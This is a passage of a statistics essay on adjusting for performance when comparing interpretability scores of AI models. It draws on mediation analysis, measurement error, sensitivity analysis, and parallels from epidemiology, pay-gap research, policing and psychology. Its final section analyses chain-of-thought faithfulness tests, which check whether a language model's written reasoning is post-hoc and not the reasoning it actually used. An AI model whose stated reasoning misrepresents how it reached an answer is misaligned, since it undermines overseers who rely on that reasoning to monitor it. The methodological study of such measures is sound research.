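where 0.49 is the correlation between performance and the score. This is too low because $L$ raises both of them, which inflates the coefficient on performance from 0.20 to 0.38. The adjustment then subtracts 0.38 × 0.54, or about 0.21, from the total effect when it should subtract 0.108. Adding $L$ as a second control corrects the coefficient on performance, but it also blocks the path from the method through $L$ to the score. The coefficient on $X$ falls to 0, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the method helps only by improving performance.

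Stijn Vansteelandt and other biostatisticians developed a way round this, sequential g-estimation, which separates the two jobs:

1. Regress the score on $X$, $L$ and $P$, and keep only the coefficient on performance, which is 0.2.
2. Subtract that much of performance from every model's score, giving $S^* = S - 0.2P$. Then regress $S^*$ on $X$ alone.

In the example $S^*$ equals $0.5L$ plus noise, so its slope on $X$ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the direct effect.

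| Analysis | Coefficient on $X$ | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.41 | total effect |
| Control for $P$ | 0.20 | neither effect |
| Control for $P$ and $L$ | 0 | effect through neither $P$ nor $L$ |
| Two-step method | 0.30 | direct effect |

The second step must leave $L$ out. Lutz, Vansteelandt and Lange (2013), in *Testing for direct genetic effects using a screening step*, apply the method to genes that may affect a trait both directly and through a second trait. They warn that adjusting the final outcome for a factor like $L$ would reintroduce bias if the gene is associated with that factor. Their diagram also allows $L$ and the outcome to share unmeasured causes, which can distort the first regression's coefficient on $X$, but the method discards that coefficient. The usual standard error is wrong because the amount subtracted is an estimate, and they correct for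 this.

*Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016) introduced political scientists to the two-step method. The paper criticises the common practice of controlling for a variable on the causal pathway and checking whether the original effect disappears. In *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations in which the treatment had no effect on the outcome. The treatment and an intermediate variable both raised the mediator, and the intermediate variable lowered the outcome. Controlling for the mediator alone produced a severe bias (the numbers in their design imply a coefficient of about 0.35), while the two-step method was right on average.

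In its simple form, the two-step method assumes that the effect of performance on the score doesn't vary with $L$. *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2018) describes an alternative that can relax this assumption. In the example, this method replaces $L$ with the part that $X$ doesn't predict, $L - 0.6X$, and regresses the score on $X$, $P$ and this residual. This single regression for the score again gives a coefficient of 0.30 on $X$.

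Both methods require measuring $L$ and every other common cause of performance and score. A laboratory can record how far its own training runs moved the weights. Other companies often don't publish their models' starting weights, in which case the researcher has only the 0.41 and the 0.20.

### Imperfect measures of performance

The calculations so far have treated $P$ as known exactly. In practice, researchers control for accuracy on some test, which only partly measures the skill they have in mind. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects true differences.

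In the earlier confounder example, performance raised $X$ by 0.8 and the score by 0.5, and adjusting for it correctly reduced the coefficient on $X$ from 0.40 to 0. With a measure of reliability 0.7, the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.7)}{1 - 0.8^2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.552} \approx 0.22.$$

More than half of the spurious association remains. An association of 0.09 would remain even with a reliability of 0.9. The mediator example has the same correlations, so the same 0.22 would wrongly appear there as a direct effect.

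Test length alone can make reliability this low. If models' true accuracies are around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 100-question test measures each accuracy with a standard error of 4 points, so its reliability is 25/(25 + 16), or 0.61. With 500 questions, it is 0.89. But if the models are closer together, with a standard deviation of 2 points, even the 500-question test has a reliability of only 0.56. Restricting a study to models of similar accuracy therefore makes the remaining differences in accuracy harder to control for. These figures do not account for the gap between accuracy on one test and broader capability.

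*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the association remained statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

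Larger samples make such false findings more common, because the bias stays the same while the margin of error shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, at a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate rises from the intended 5% to 7% for 30 observations with correlations of 0.6, and to 25% for 30,000 observations with correlations of only 0.2. Studies that analyse thousands of separate answers are therefore more prone to false positives than studies of a dozen models, which avoid them mainly because they can detect so little.

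Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error explicitly. In the confounder example, the imperfect measure has correlations of 0.67 with $X$ and 0.42 with the score. Dividing each by the square root of the reliability, √0.7, recovers the true correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, and the adjusted coefficient returns to 0. This correction requires an estimate of reliability, which a researcher could get by scoring the models on two halves of the test, but that would not show whether the test measures the right skill.

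### Lack of overlap

Stratification fails when no performance band contains both kinds of model. A regression still returns a coefficient, but only by extrapolating.

Suppose the score depends only on accuracy. It rises by 2 points for each percentage point of accuracy up to 60%, where it reaches 60, and then stays level. The old method has produced models at 50% and 60% accuracy, which score 40 and 60. The new method has produced models at 80% and 90%, which both score 60. A regression with method and accuracy as predictors fits a slope of 1, halfway between the slopes in the two groups. The new method's models are 30 points more accurate on average, so the regression predicts that they should score 30 points higher. They score only 10 points higher, so it estimates the method's effect as −20, although the true effect is 0. A table of coefficients would not reveal the problem, but a plot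 of score against accuracy, with the methods in different colours, would show two separate clusters.

Even a large dataset can have little or no overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares groups of five models, selected for diversity, with random groups of similar accuracy. Its 38 models can form 501,942 groups of five. When the random groups also had to have a similar value on a second measure of diversity, some comparisons had fewer than 50 matches, and in one version of the analysis at least one selected group matched only itself.

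*Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) presents a method for estimating controlled direct effects that also assesses whether the data contain the comparison it needs. Missing comparisons are a particular concern when the treatment is continuous, as model size is, and collecting more models may not supply them. If no small model can reach the accuracy of a large one, the direct effect of size at that accuracy involves a small model that nobody can build. The researcher can restrict the claim to the range of accuracy that both small and large models reach, or report the total effect.

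### Straight lines, curves and ranks

Even where models overlap, the result can depend on the shape the analyst chooses for the relationship with performance, as it did in the study of correlated failures. The researchers wanted only to know whether diversity between models predicts shared failures, so an adjusted association could answer their question without any claim about causes. For each of 703 pairs of models, they controlled for the pair's average accuracy and for the gap in accuracy between its members, in three ways:

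| Form of the capability controls | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to 0.034 |
| Quadratic | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Rank | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

The linear form uses the two accuracy variables as they are. The quadratic form adds their squares and their product, which allows for curves. The rank form replaces each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, so it can handle many relationships that consistently rise or fall but are not straight lines.

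The researchers traced the weak linear result to curvature. After the linear adjustment, the squares and the product still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared failures and some of that in the diversity measure. On seven of the ten tests, these leftover parts were positively correlated, which pulled the negative association towards zero. This is a good reason to prefer one of the other two forms. The choice of capability variables also mattered. Controlling for the gap but not the average gave −0.053.

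The three intervals overlap considerably, so the results don't contradict one another. But a researcher who ran only the linear version might have reported no clear association, and one who ran all three could have published only the most convenient result. Researchers can prevent such selective reporting by choosing a version before seeing the results or by reporting every version, as this study does.

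### Sensitivity to unmeasured common causes

No regression can rule out an unmeasured common cause of performance and score. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Acharya and colleagues derive a formula for the two-step method, which can be rearranged as

$$\text{direct effect} = \hat\beta + \delta \cdot \frac{s_S}{s_P} \cdot \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

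Here $\hat\beta$ is the two-step estimate and $\delta$ is the effect of $X$ on performance. The residual standard deviations from the regressions for the score and performance are $s_S$ and $s_P$. The unknown is $\rho$, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on performance and those on the score.

In a study with the numbers from the weights example, $\hat\beta$ is 0.30, $\delta$ is 0.54 and the ratio of standard deviations is about 0.99. The true direct effect would be 0.47 if $\rho$ were 0.3 and 0.13 if $\rho$ were −0.3. It would reach 0 only if $\rho$ were about −0.49. Better data would probably raise both performance and the score, which would make $\rho$ positive and 0.30 an underestimate.

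To make $\rho$ easier to judge, Acharya and colleagues express it in terms of how much unexplained variation a hidden cause accounts for. The square of $\rho$ is the share it explains in performance multiplied by the share it explains in the score. To remove the direct effect, a hidden cause would therefore need to explain about 49% of the unexplained variation in each, and raise one while lowering the other. They suggest comparing such figures with the shares explained by variables the study did measure. In the example, $L$ explains 14% of the variation in performance that $X$ leaves unexplained, and 19% of the variation in the score that $X$ and $P$ leave unexplained, so the hidden cause would have to be much stronger than $L$. This would be less reassuring in a comparison across developers, because computing power and data can determine most of a model's performance.

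The formula relies on linear relationships. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* gives limits on natural direct effects without modeling the relationships, using only two numbers that describe the hidden cause.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, introduced the robustness value for ordinary regression coefficients. A hidden cause that explains less than this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero. For a correlation of 0.40 with no other controls, the robustness value is 0.35. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, extend the idea to direct and indirect effects, where the hidden cause may also affect the mediator.

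Zhang and Ding calculate the robustness value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate, which matters when a study has few models. For example, a correlation of 0.40 among twelve models has a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.79. Because the interval includes zero, its robustness value is 0, and chance could explain the correlation without a hidden cause.

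## How other sciences handled the same choice

Epidemiologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists have all had to decide whether to adjust for a variable that the thing they are studying may affect. Some of their disputes have lasted decades, and most have involved far more data than any comparison of AI models.

### The birth-weight paradox

Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to be born small and to die in infancy. But the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy found that among small babies, those of smokers had the lower death rate. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reversed above about 3,000 grams, and later studies found similar crossovers when comparing twins with single babies and older mothers with younger ones.

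*The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) analysed births in the United States in 1991. Infants of smokers died at 1.55 times the rate of other infants, but among infants who weighed less than 2,500 grams, the ratio was 0.79. If the second ratio were a causal effect, smoking would protect small babies.

They explained the reversal as collider bias. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do rarer and more dangerous conditions, such as birth defects. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's account of why this matters. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably the reason that the baby is small. If she didn't, there must be another reason, which may be much worse for the baby. Invented figures for 10,000 babies in each group show how large the distortion can be:

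| Type of baby | Non-smokers: babies | Non-smokers: deaths | Smokers: babies | Smokers: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth defect, low weight | 200 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
| No defect, low weight | 200 | 1 | 800 | 8 |
| No defect, normal weight | 9,600 | 48 | 9,000 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 89 | 10,000 | 148 |

Smoking raises the death rate in every row, and the overall ratio is 1.66. But half of the non-smokers' small babies have a defect, compared with a fifth of the smokers'. The death rate among small babies is therefore 10.3% for non-smokers and 5.8% for smokers, a ratio of 0.57. A researcher who knew which babies had defects could compare babies with the same defect status. Without that information, stratifying by weight wrongly makes smoking look protective for small babies.

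Hidden causes could produce the reversal, but this explanation doesn't measure them, and epidemiologists have proposed other explanations. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing curves to differences in how fast the birth rate rises early in pregnancy. It also describes a rival school that divides deaths by the number of fetuses still at risk instead of the number of births, which makes the crossover disappear. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes the same problem with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When researchers separate out the part of its effect that comes through early delivery, the remaining direct effect appears to protect the baby. The cause of the crossover is less settled than the practical lesson that a ratio of 0.79 among small babies is not evidence that smoking helps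 them.

If a new training method lowers accuracy somewhat, a model's accuracy after training plays much the same role as birth weight, and faulty training data plays the role of birth defects. Unlike epidemiologists, AI researchers can assign the treatment, here the training method, at random. But they have far fewer cases to study. The reversal was clear across millions of births, while a reversal among a dozen models could easily be due to chance.

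### Pay gaps adjusted for occupation

Labour economists often hold a mediator fixed on purpose. Women earn less than men on average, partly because they work in different occupations, and many studies report the gap both before and after adjusting for occupation. The usual method fits a regression for pay and then splits the average gap into parts:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_k b_k\,(\bar{x}_{k,\text{men}} - \bar{x}_{k,\text{women}}) + \text{unexplained part}.$$

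Each $\bar{x}_k$ is a group's average for one characteristic, such as years of experience, and $b_k$ is the difference in pay associated with one more unit of that characteristic.

Blau and Kahn (2016), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, applied this kind of analysis to American survey data from 1980 to 2010. The gap shrank considerably over that period. By 2010, education and experience together explained little of what remained, but occupation and industry still mattered. In Our World in Data's chart of their results, *Decomposition of the gender wage gap, 2010*, occupation accounted for 32.9% of the gap, industry for 17.6% and experience for 14.1%. Education accounted for −5.9%, meaning that women would have been expected to earn more than men based on education alone. The remaining 38% was unexplained, so adjustment would reduce a raw gap of 20%, for example, to about 8%.

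The adjusted pay gap compares men and women who do similar work, so it can miss discrimination in who gets which job. A firm might pay managers $60,000 and clerks $40,000, regardless of sex. If half of the men and a tenth of the women are managers, men average $50,000 and women $42,000. Adjusting for occupation reduces this $8,000 gap to zero. If the firm refuses to promote women, the whole gap is due to discrimination, but the adjusted figure doesn't show it. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that discrimination can occur at every stage leading to a woman's pay, so adjusted figures can radically understate it.

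Adjustment can also remove causes other than discrimination. Blau and Kahn give the example of attitudes to risk. If women tend to avoid occupations with unpredictable earnings, a regression that controls for occupation also removes the effect of that preference. The share of the gap attributed to occupation therefore doesn't show how much comes from employers' decisions and how much from workers' choices. The unexplained part also contains every difference that the survey didn't record, so it doesn't measure discrimination either, although people often read it that way.

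Some economists still report the adjusted gap because they want to compare like with like, which The Common Reader's *Reflections On the Gender Gap* describes as the economist's goal. An employer checking whether it pays men and women equally for the same job also needs a comparison within jobs, which the raw gap can't provide. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the adjusted figure, and economists have not settled it by choosing one number. Publishing the raw gap with the full breakdown at least lets readers see how much of the gap each adjustment removes.

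Studies of AI models could adopt the same practice and report the total difference in scores alongside the part associated with accuracy. They should be as cautious about the remainder, which contains measurement error and every unmeasured difference between the models. Calling it "interpretability apart from performance" would be the same mistake as calling the unexplained 38% discrimination.

However, the argument for holding the mediator fixed is weaker for AI models. Hiring and pay-setting are separate decisions, often made by different people, so it makes sense to examine pay-setting by itself. But a training run usually produces a model's accuracy and interpretability together, so there may be no separate decision for the adjusted score to isolate.

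### Police records of people who were stopped

Pay surveys record everyone's occupation, but police records generally cover only the people whom officers stopped, so any analysis of them has to hold the mediator (being stopped) fixed. Economists and political scientists have used such records to test whether officers use force more readily against minorities. They typically compare how often officers use force in stops of minority and white civilians, controlling for the circumstances.

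Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this comparison is biased if race affects who gets stopped. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious crimes but stop minorities for minor matters too. Recorded stops of white people will then be more dangerous on average and more likely to involve force. Officers could treat minorities worse both in deciding whom to stop and in using force, and still appear unbiased, or even biased against white people.

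Their correction uses the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white, $\rho$. Force would not have occurred in those encounters, because there would have been no stop. Among minority stops, the effect of race on the rate of force is therefore

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{minority}} - F_{\text{white}}) + \rho\, F_{\text{white}},$$

where $F$ is the rate of force in each group's recorded stops. If officers used force in 22% of minority stops and 20% of white stops, the simple comparison would give 2 percentage points. With $\rho = 0.32$, the corrected effect is 8.4 points.

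The records don't contain $\rho$, so Knox and colleagues took two estimates of it from earlier research on New York. A study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with past arrest rates, implied a value of 0.32 for Black civilians. The other estimate came from how often a stop produced evidence of the suspected crime, which was 3.8% for white suspects and 2.5% for Black suspects. If the extra stops of Black people produced no evidence, removing 34% of all stops of Black people would make the two rates equal. If some produced evidence, the share would have to be higher, so 34% is a minimum.

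They then reanalysed about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. The usual method implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The corrected figure was 39%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported a coding error that slightly changed some estimates for Black civilians but none of the conclusions.

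The correction assumes that the controls capture every relevant difference between the circumstances in which police encounter minority and white civilians. It also assumes that officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority, and that force is at least as likely in encounters that would lead to a stop regardless of race as in discretionary ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is strong, but point out that the usual method needs it too.

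They also suggested that their criticism applies to many other studies of discrimination. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that some of these studies ask a narrower question that the data can answer. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the file on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. The quantity they want to estimate is

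$$E\big[\,Y(\text{Black}) - Y(\text{white}) \mid \text{arrested}\,\big],$$

where $Y$ is the charging decision that the prosecutor would make on perceiving the person as Black or as white. It measures discrimination by the prosecutor among people already arrested, and leaves out discrimination by the police.

Estimating it requires a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded case details, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. The data must also include comparable cases for both groups. In simulations with discriminatory arrests, the estimates were accurate when the analysis included everything the prosecutor saw. When the analysis left out the officer's report, they understated discrimination, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

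They also studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 points lower, with an interval of 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. A sensitivity analysis showed that an unrecorded factor as informative as the alleged offence could change the sign of this difference. They interpret the results as evidence that race had a limited effect on charging in that county, which seems fair, but the estimate depends heavily on how complete the files were.

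This reply does not answer the criticism of the original studies of force. Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force is a hard case, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to imagine the person's perceived race changing between the two decisions. Both sides need better data. Knox and Mummolo (2020), in *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias*, call for records of people whom officers see but don't stop. Highway cameras could provide these records for drivers, and researchers could then estimate the effect of race across all encounters.

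For AI models, the equivalent of a police stop is a developer's decision to release a model, which depends partly on accuracy. A researcher who compares interpretability tools by applying them all to every released model is in the same position as the prosecutor. The models were selected before the tools were applied, so the missing models can't bias the comparison. A researcher who compares training methods among released models has the problem that Knox and colleagues describe. The missing models are easier to recover than the missing cases in policing, at least for the developer, which can keep and score its failed models.

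### How well people judge their own answers

The closest parallel is in psychology, in the study of metacognition, which includes the ability to tell whether one's own answers are right. In a typical experiment, a participant makes a series of choices between two options, such as whether a pattern tilts left or right, and rates their confidence in each. Someone with good metacognition is confident when right and unsure when wrong. *The future of metacognition research* explains that the obvious measure of this ability, the correlation between confidence and correctness, also changes with performance on the task itself.

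Psychologists measure task performance with $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). In the model behind it, each option produces a noisy internal signal, and $d'$ is the distance between the averages of the two signals, in standard deviations. For a participant with no bias towards either option, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers and a $d'$ of 2 to about 84%.

Maniscalco and Lau devised a measure of metacognition in the same units, meta-$d'$. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines it as the $d'$ that someone with ideal metacognition, and the same bias towards one option, would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. Someone who used all the information behind their choices when rating their confidence would have a meta-$d'$ equal to their $d'$. Dividing one by the other therefore gives a measure of efficiency:

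$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

Suppose that Anna has a meta-$d'$ of 1.0 and a $d'$ of 2.0, while Ben has 0.8 and 1.0. Anna ranks first on raw meta-$d'$, but dividing by $d'$ puts Ben first, with a ratio of 0.8 to her 0.5. Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A colleague deciding whose confidence to rely on in this task should prefer Anna, because her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better. A psychologist studying self-knowledge would be more interested in Ben, because he makes better use of the information he has.

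The ratio is useful for the second purpose only if it doesn't depend on task performance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this with data from three experiments that varied how hard the stimuli were to tell apart. Making the stimuli easier to tell apart should not change a person's metacognitive ability, so a good measure should stay the same. This is a negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause can't operate, so any association reveals bias.

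Rahnev tested five raw measures and two adjusted versions of each, one that divides the measure by a baseline and one that subtracts the baseline. The baseline for meta-$d'$ is $d'$. For the other measures, it is the value expected of an ideal self-judge with the same task performance. The table shows the average change from the hardest to the easiest condition in standardised units (Cohen's $d$), where 0 would be ideal and 0.2 is conventionally small.

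| Measure | Raw | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-$d'$ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| Area under the confidence curve | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Rank correlation of confidence and correctness | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Ordinary correlation of confidence and correctness | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

All the raw measures rose steeply as the task got easier. Division removed most of this dependence but overcorrected slightly, and subtraction overcorrected more in every case. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, which used both simulations and experimental data, likewise found that the difference measure depends heavily on task performance and that the ratio depends on it much less.

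The ratio has drawbacks. It can require dividing by a number near zero, so Rahnev recommends tasks easy enough to keep $d'$ above 1. It was also less repeatable in the one dataset that tested people on several days, where its day-to-day reliability was only 0.42 with 400 trials, while the most repeatable raw measure reached 0.75. Part of the raw measures' advantage may come from their dependence on task performance, which is itself fairly stable. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect but that the ratio remains a good default. When performance could plausibly explain a result, Rahnev advises checking the result with a measure based on an explicit model of how people form confidence.

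AI researchers could copy this test by making a task easier in a way that shouldn't affect how interpretable the model is, then checking whether the adjusted score stays the same. They would need to choose the change carefully, because an easier question might change how a language model reasons. Rahnev similarly excludes changes such as adding a second task, because they might affect metacognition itself.

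Psychologists divide meta-$d'$ by $d'$ because their theory predicts that the two will be equal in an ideal self-judge. No comparable theory predicts how often a model with 80% accuracy should acknowledge a hint, so dividing an acknowledgment rate by accuracy lacks that justification. The circuit scores in *MIB* are better candidates for division, because the full model's performance provides a natural reference point.

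### Matching groups in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers often compare patients with healthy people while both do a task, such as remembering a series of letters. If the patients make more mistakes, a difference in brain activity could come from their illness or from making errors, trying harder or giving up. Some researchers therefore compare only patients and healthy participants who performed equally well.

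The objection is that the matched participants may not represent either group. Suppose that patients average 70% on the task and healthy people 86%, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each group. A study that matches participants at 78% compares patients one standard deviation above their group's average, at about the 84th percentile, with healthy people one standard deviation below theirs, at about the 16th. These patients may have a milder illness, and the healthy participants may have been tired or had an undiagnosed problem. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design* (1970) made the general point that matching groups on one variable can make them less alike on others.

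Some of the match may also be luck. If the test has a reliability of 0.7, the selected patients would average 75.6% on a second test and the healthy participants 80.4%, a gap of nearly 5 points in the skill the researcher thought was equal.

Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing conditions in which the same people perform equally well. In *Relative Blindsight in Normal Observers and the Neural Correlate of Visual Consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) showed participants briefly flashed shapes, each followed by a second image that made the shape harder to see. At two different delays between the images, participants identified the shapes equally accurately but reported seeing them more often at one delay than the other. The researchers could then look for brain activity associated with awareness without selecting unusual participants. This design requires a manipulation that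 changes the property being studied without changing accuracy, which may not exist for every question.

Models B and C, the matched pair among the four invented models, have the same weakness as the matched patients. B is the more accurate of the two old models and C the less accurate of the two new ones, so something other than the training method probably made B unusually good or C unusually bad, and it may also have affected their interpretability scores. Testing models again costs much less than bringing patients back to a scanner, so researchers can at least check the match on a fresh set of questions. They can also train models to match, which has no equivalent in research on patients.

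## Faithfulness scores that depend on accuracy by construction

Accuracy can affect an interpretability score because of how the score is calculated, whether or not it affects how interpretable the model is. The clearest example is a 2023 test of chain-of-thought faithfulness. The models in that study are long obsolete, but the debate about its results was largely about whether to adjust for performance.

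### The same-answer test

A language model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Its chain of thought would then be "post-hoc", an account composed after the conclusion was fixed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this by asking a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought and counting how often the two answers matched:

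$$A = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer both times}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" treats high agreement between a model's answers with and without its reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness, because reasoning that doesn't change the answer gives little reason to think the model used it. The paper also acknowledges that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which changes the answer can be unfaithful. The study had no independent way to check how the models reached their answers.

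They applied the test to a family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of eight question sets, agreement was lowest for the 13-billion-parameter model and higher for both smaller and larger ones. They concluded that reasoning seems faithful only in models with a certain level of capability on a task, and that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

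Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy without a chain of thought and $q$ its accuracy with one. It gets at most a share $(1-p) + (1-q)$ of the questions wrong on at least one attempt. On all the others it is right both times, and since each question has only one right answer, the two answers must match. Agreement also can't exceed $1 - |p - q|$, because an answer that goes from right to wrong, or the reverse, has changed. Therefore

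$$p + q - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|.$$

If both accuracies are 0.95, agreement is at least 0.90, no matter how much the model relies on its reasoning. If both are 0.50, agreement could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The table applies the lower limit to the published accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from a related test by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer. Its values are roughly the average share of answers that changed, so a higher value suggests more faithful reasoning.

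| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Most answers that could change | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 100% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 61% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 78% | 0.11 |
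| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 34% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 22% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 8% | 0.02 |

Across these eight sets, the early-answering score correlates at −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the score had little to do with how much the chain of thought improved accuracy. LogiQA, for example, has the second-highest score although reasoning barely helped. The limit makes this less surprising, because a model that gets most questions wrong can change many of its answers without becoming more accurate.

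The limit doesn't fully explain the low scores. On OpenBookQA, up to 34% of answers could have changed, but fewer than 10% did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely more on written reasoning when they can't do a task without it, which would be a real difference in how they use the text. Both this explanation and the limit predict low scores on easy questions, so the table can't separate them.

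They also tested the models on adding between two and 16 numbers. Agreement rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. The models wrote out their answers instead of choosing from a list, so two wrong answers to the same sum could easily differ. Agreement would then be close to the share of sums a model got right both times, which also rises with size and falls with difficulty. The experiment controlled task difficulty but did not remove the link to accuracy.

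### A proposal to condition on performance

A reader raised this problem almost immediately, in an online forum discussion following a July 2023 post about the paper. The reader argued that performance confounded the comparison of model sizes, because larger models perform better and a model that can already answer correctly will rarely change its answer when it sees correct reasoning. The reader proposed measuring faithfulness at a given level of performance, perhaps by plotting faithfulness against performance for models of the same size, with one point for each set of questions.

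One participant agreed, adding that the measure gets noisier as performance improves, and saw this mostly as a reason to study scale with other measures or tasks. Another suggested isolating the effect of scale by comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they performed equally well. Someone then asked why that effect mattered, arguing that in almost every safety question, size is only a proxy for the best performance a developer can realistically achieve.

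The reader's reasoning describes a mediator, even though the reader called it a confounder:

$$\text{size} \rightarrow \text{performance} \rightarrow \text{score}.$$

The developer chose each model's size before training it, so the unadjusted comparison estimates the total effect of size on the score, if the models had similar training.

The question about why scale matters is a good argument for the total effect, because anyone overseeing a larger model will deal with it at its actual performance. But the total effect on the *score* is useful only if the score measures faithfulness. A participant who had worked on the research made the more basic objection that a measure that can show faithfulness only when models make mistakes will work less well as models improve.

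### Dividing by the preference for a letter

Agreement was also high for the smallest models, which performed poorly, so accuracy can't explain their agreement. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suspected that weak models favour certain answer letters. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it would look completely unfaithful.

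They repeated the test on the same eight sets of questions with three families of openly available models:

- Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters
- FLAN-T5, with 77 million to 11.3 billion, together with the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2
- Pythia DPO, with 70 million to 2.8 billion

To correct for letter preferences, they asked each model the questions twice without a chain of thought, shuffling the options in between, and measured how often it chose the same letter. They then divided agreement by this rate:

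$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad N = \text{share of questions with the same letter after shuffling}.$$

Before this correction, the Pythia DPO models showed a V-shape like the original one, but the lowest point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. After the correction, the V was much shallower. For Llama 2, agreement rose with size both before and after. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend by themselves.

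The results for ARC Easy show the two ways a model can reach high agreement. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Bentham and colleagues reordered the options between the two attempts and counted how often the model chose the same answer, whatever its letter.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement, same order | Agreement, different order |
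|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 25.6% | 25.6% | 0% | 99.4% | 25.0% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 27.6% | 23.4% | 0% | 33.6% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.6% | 83.9% | 68.4% | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.1% | 90.9% | 84.0% | 91.1% | 89.2% |

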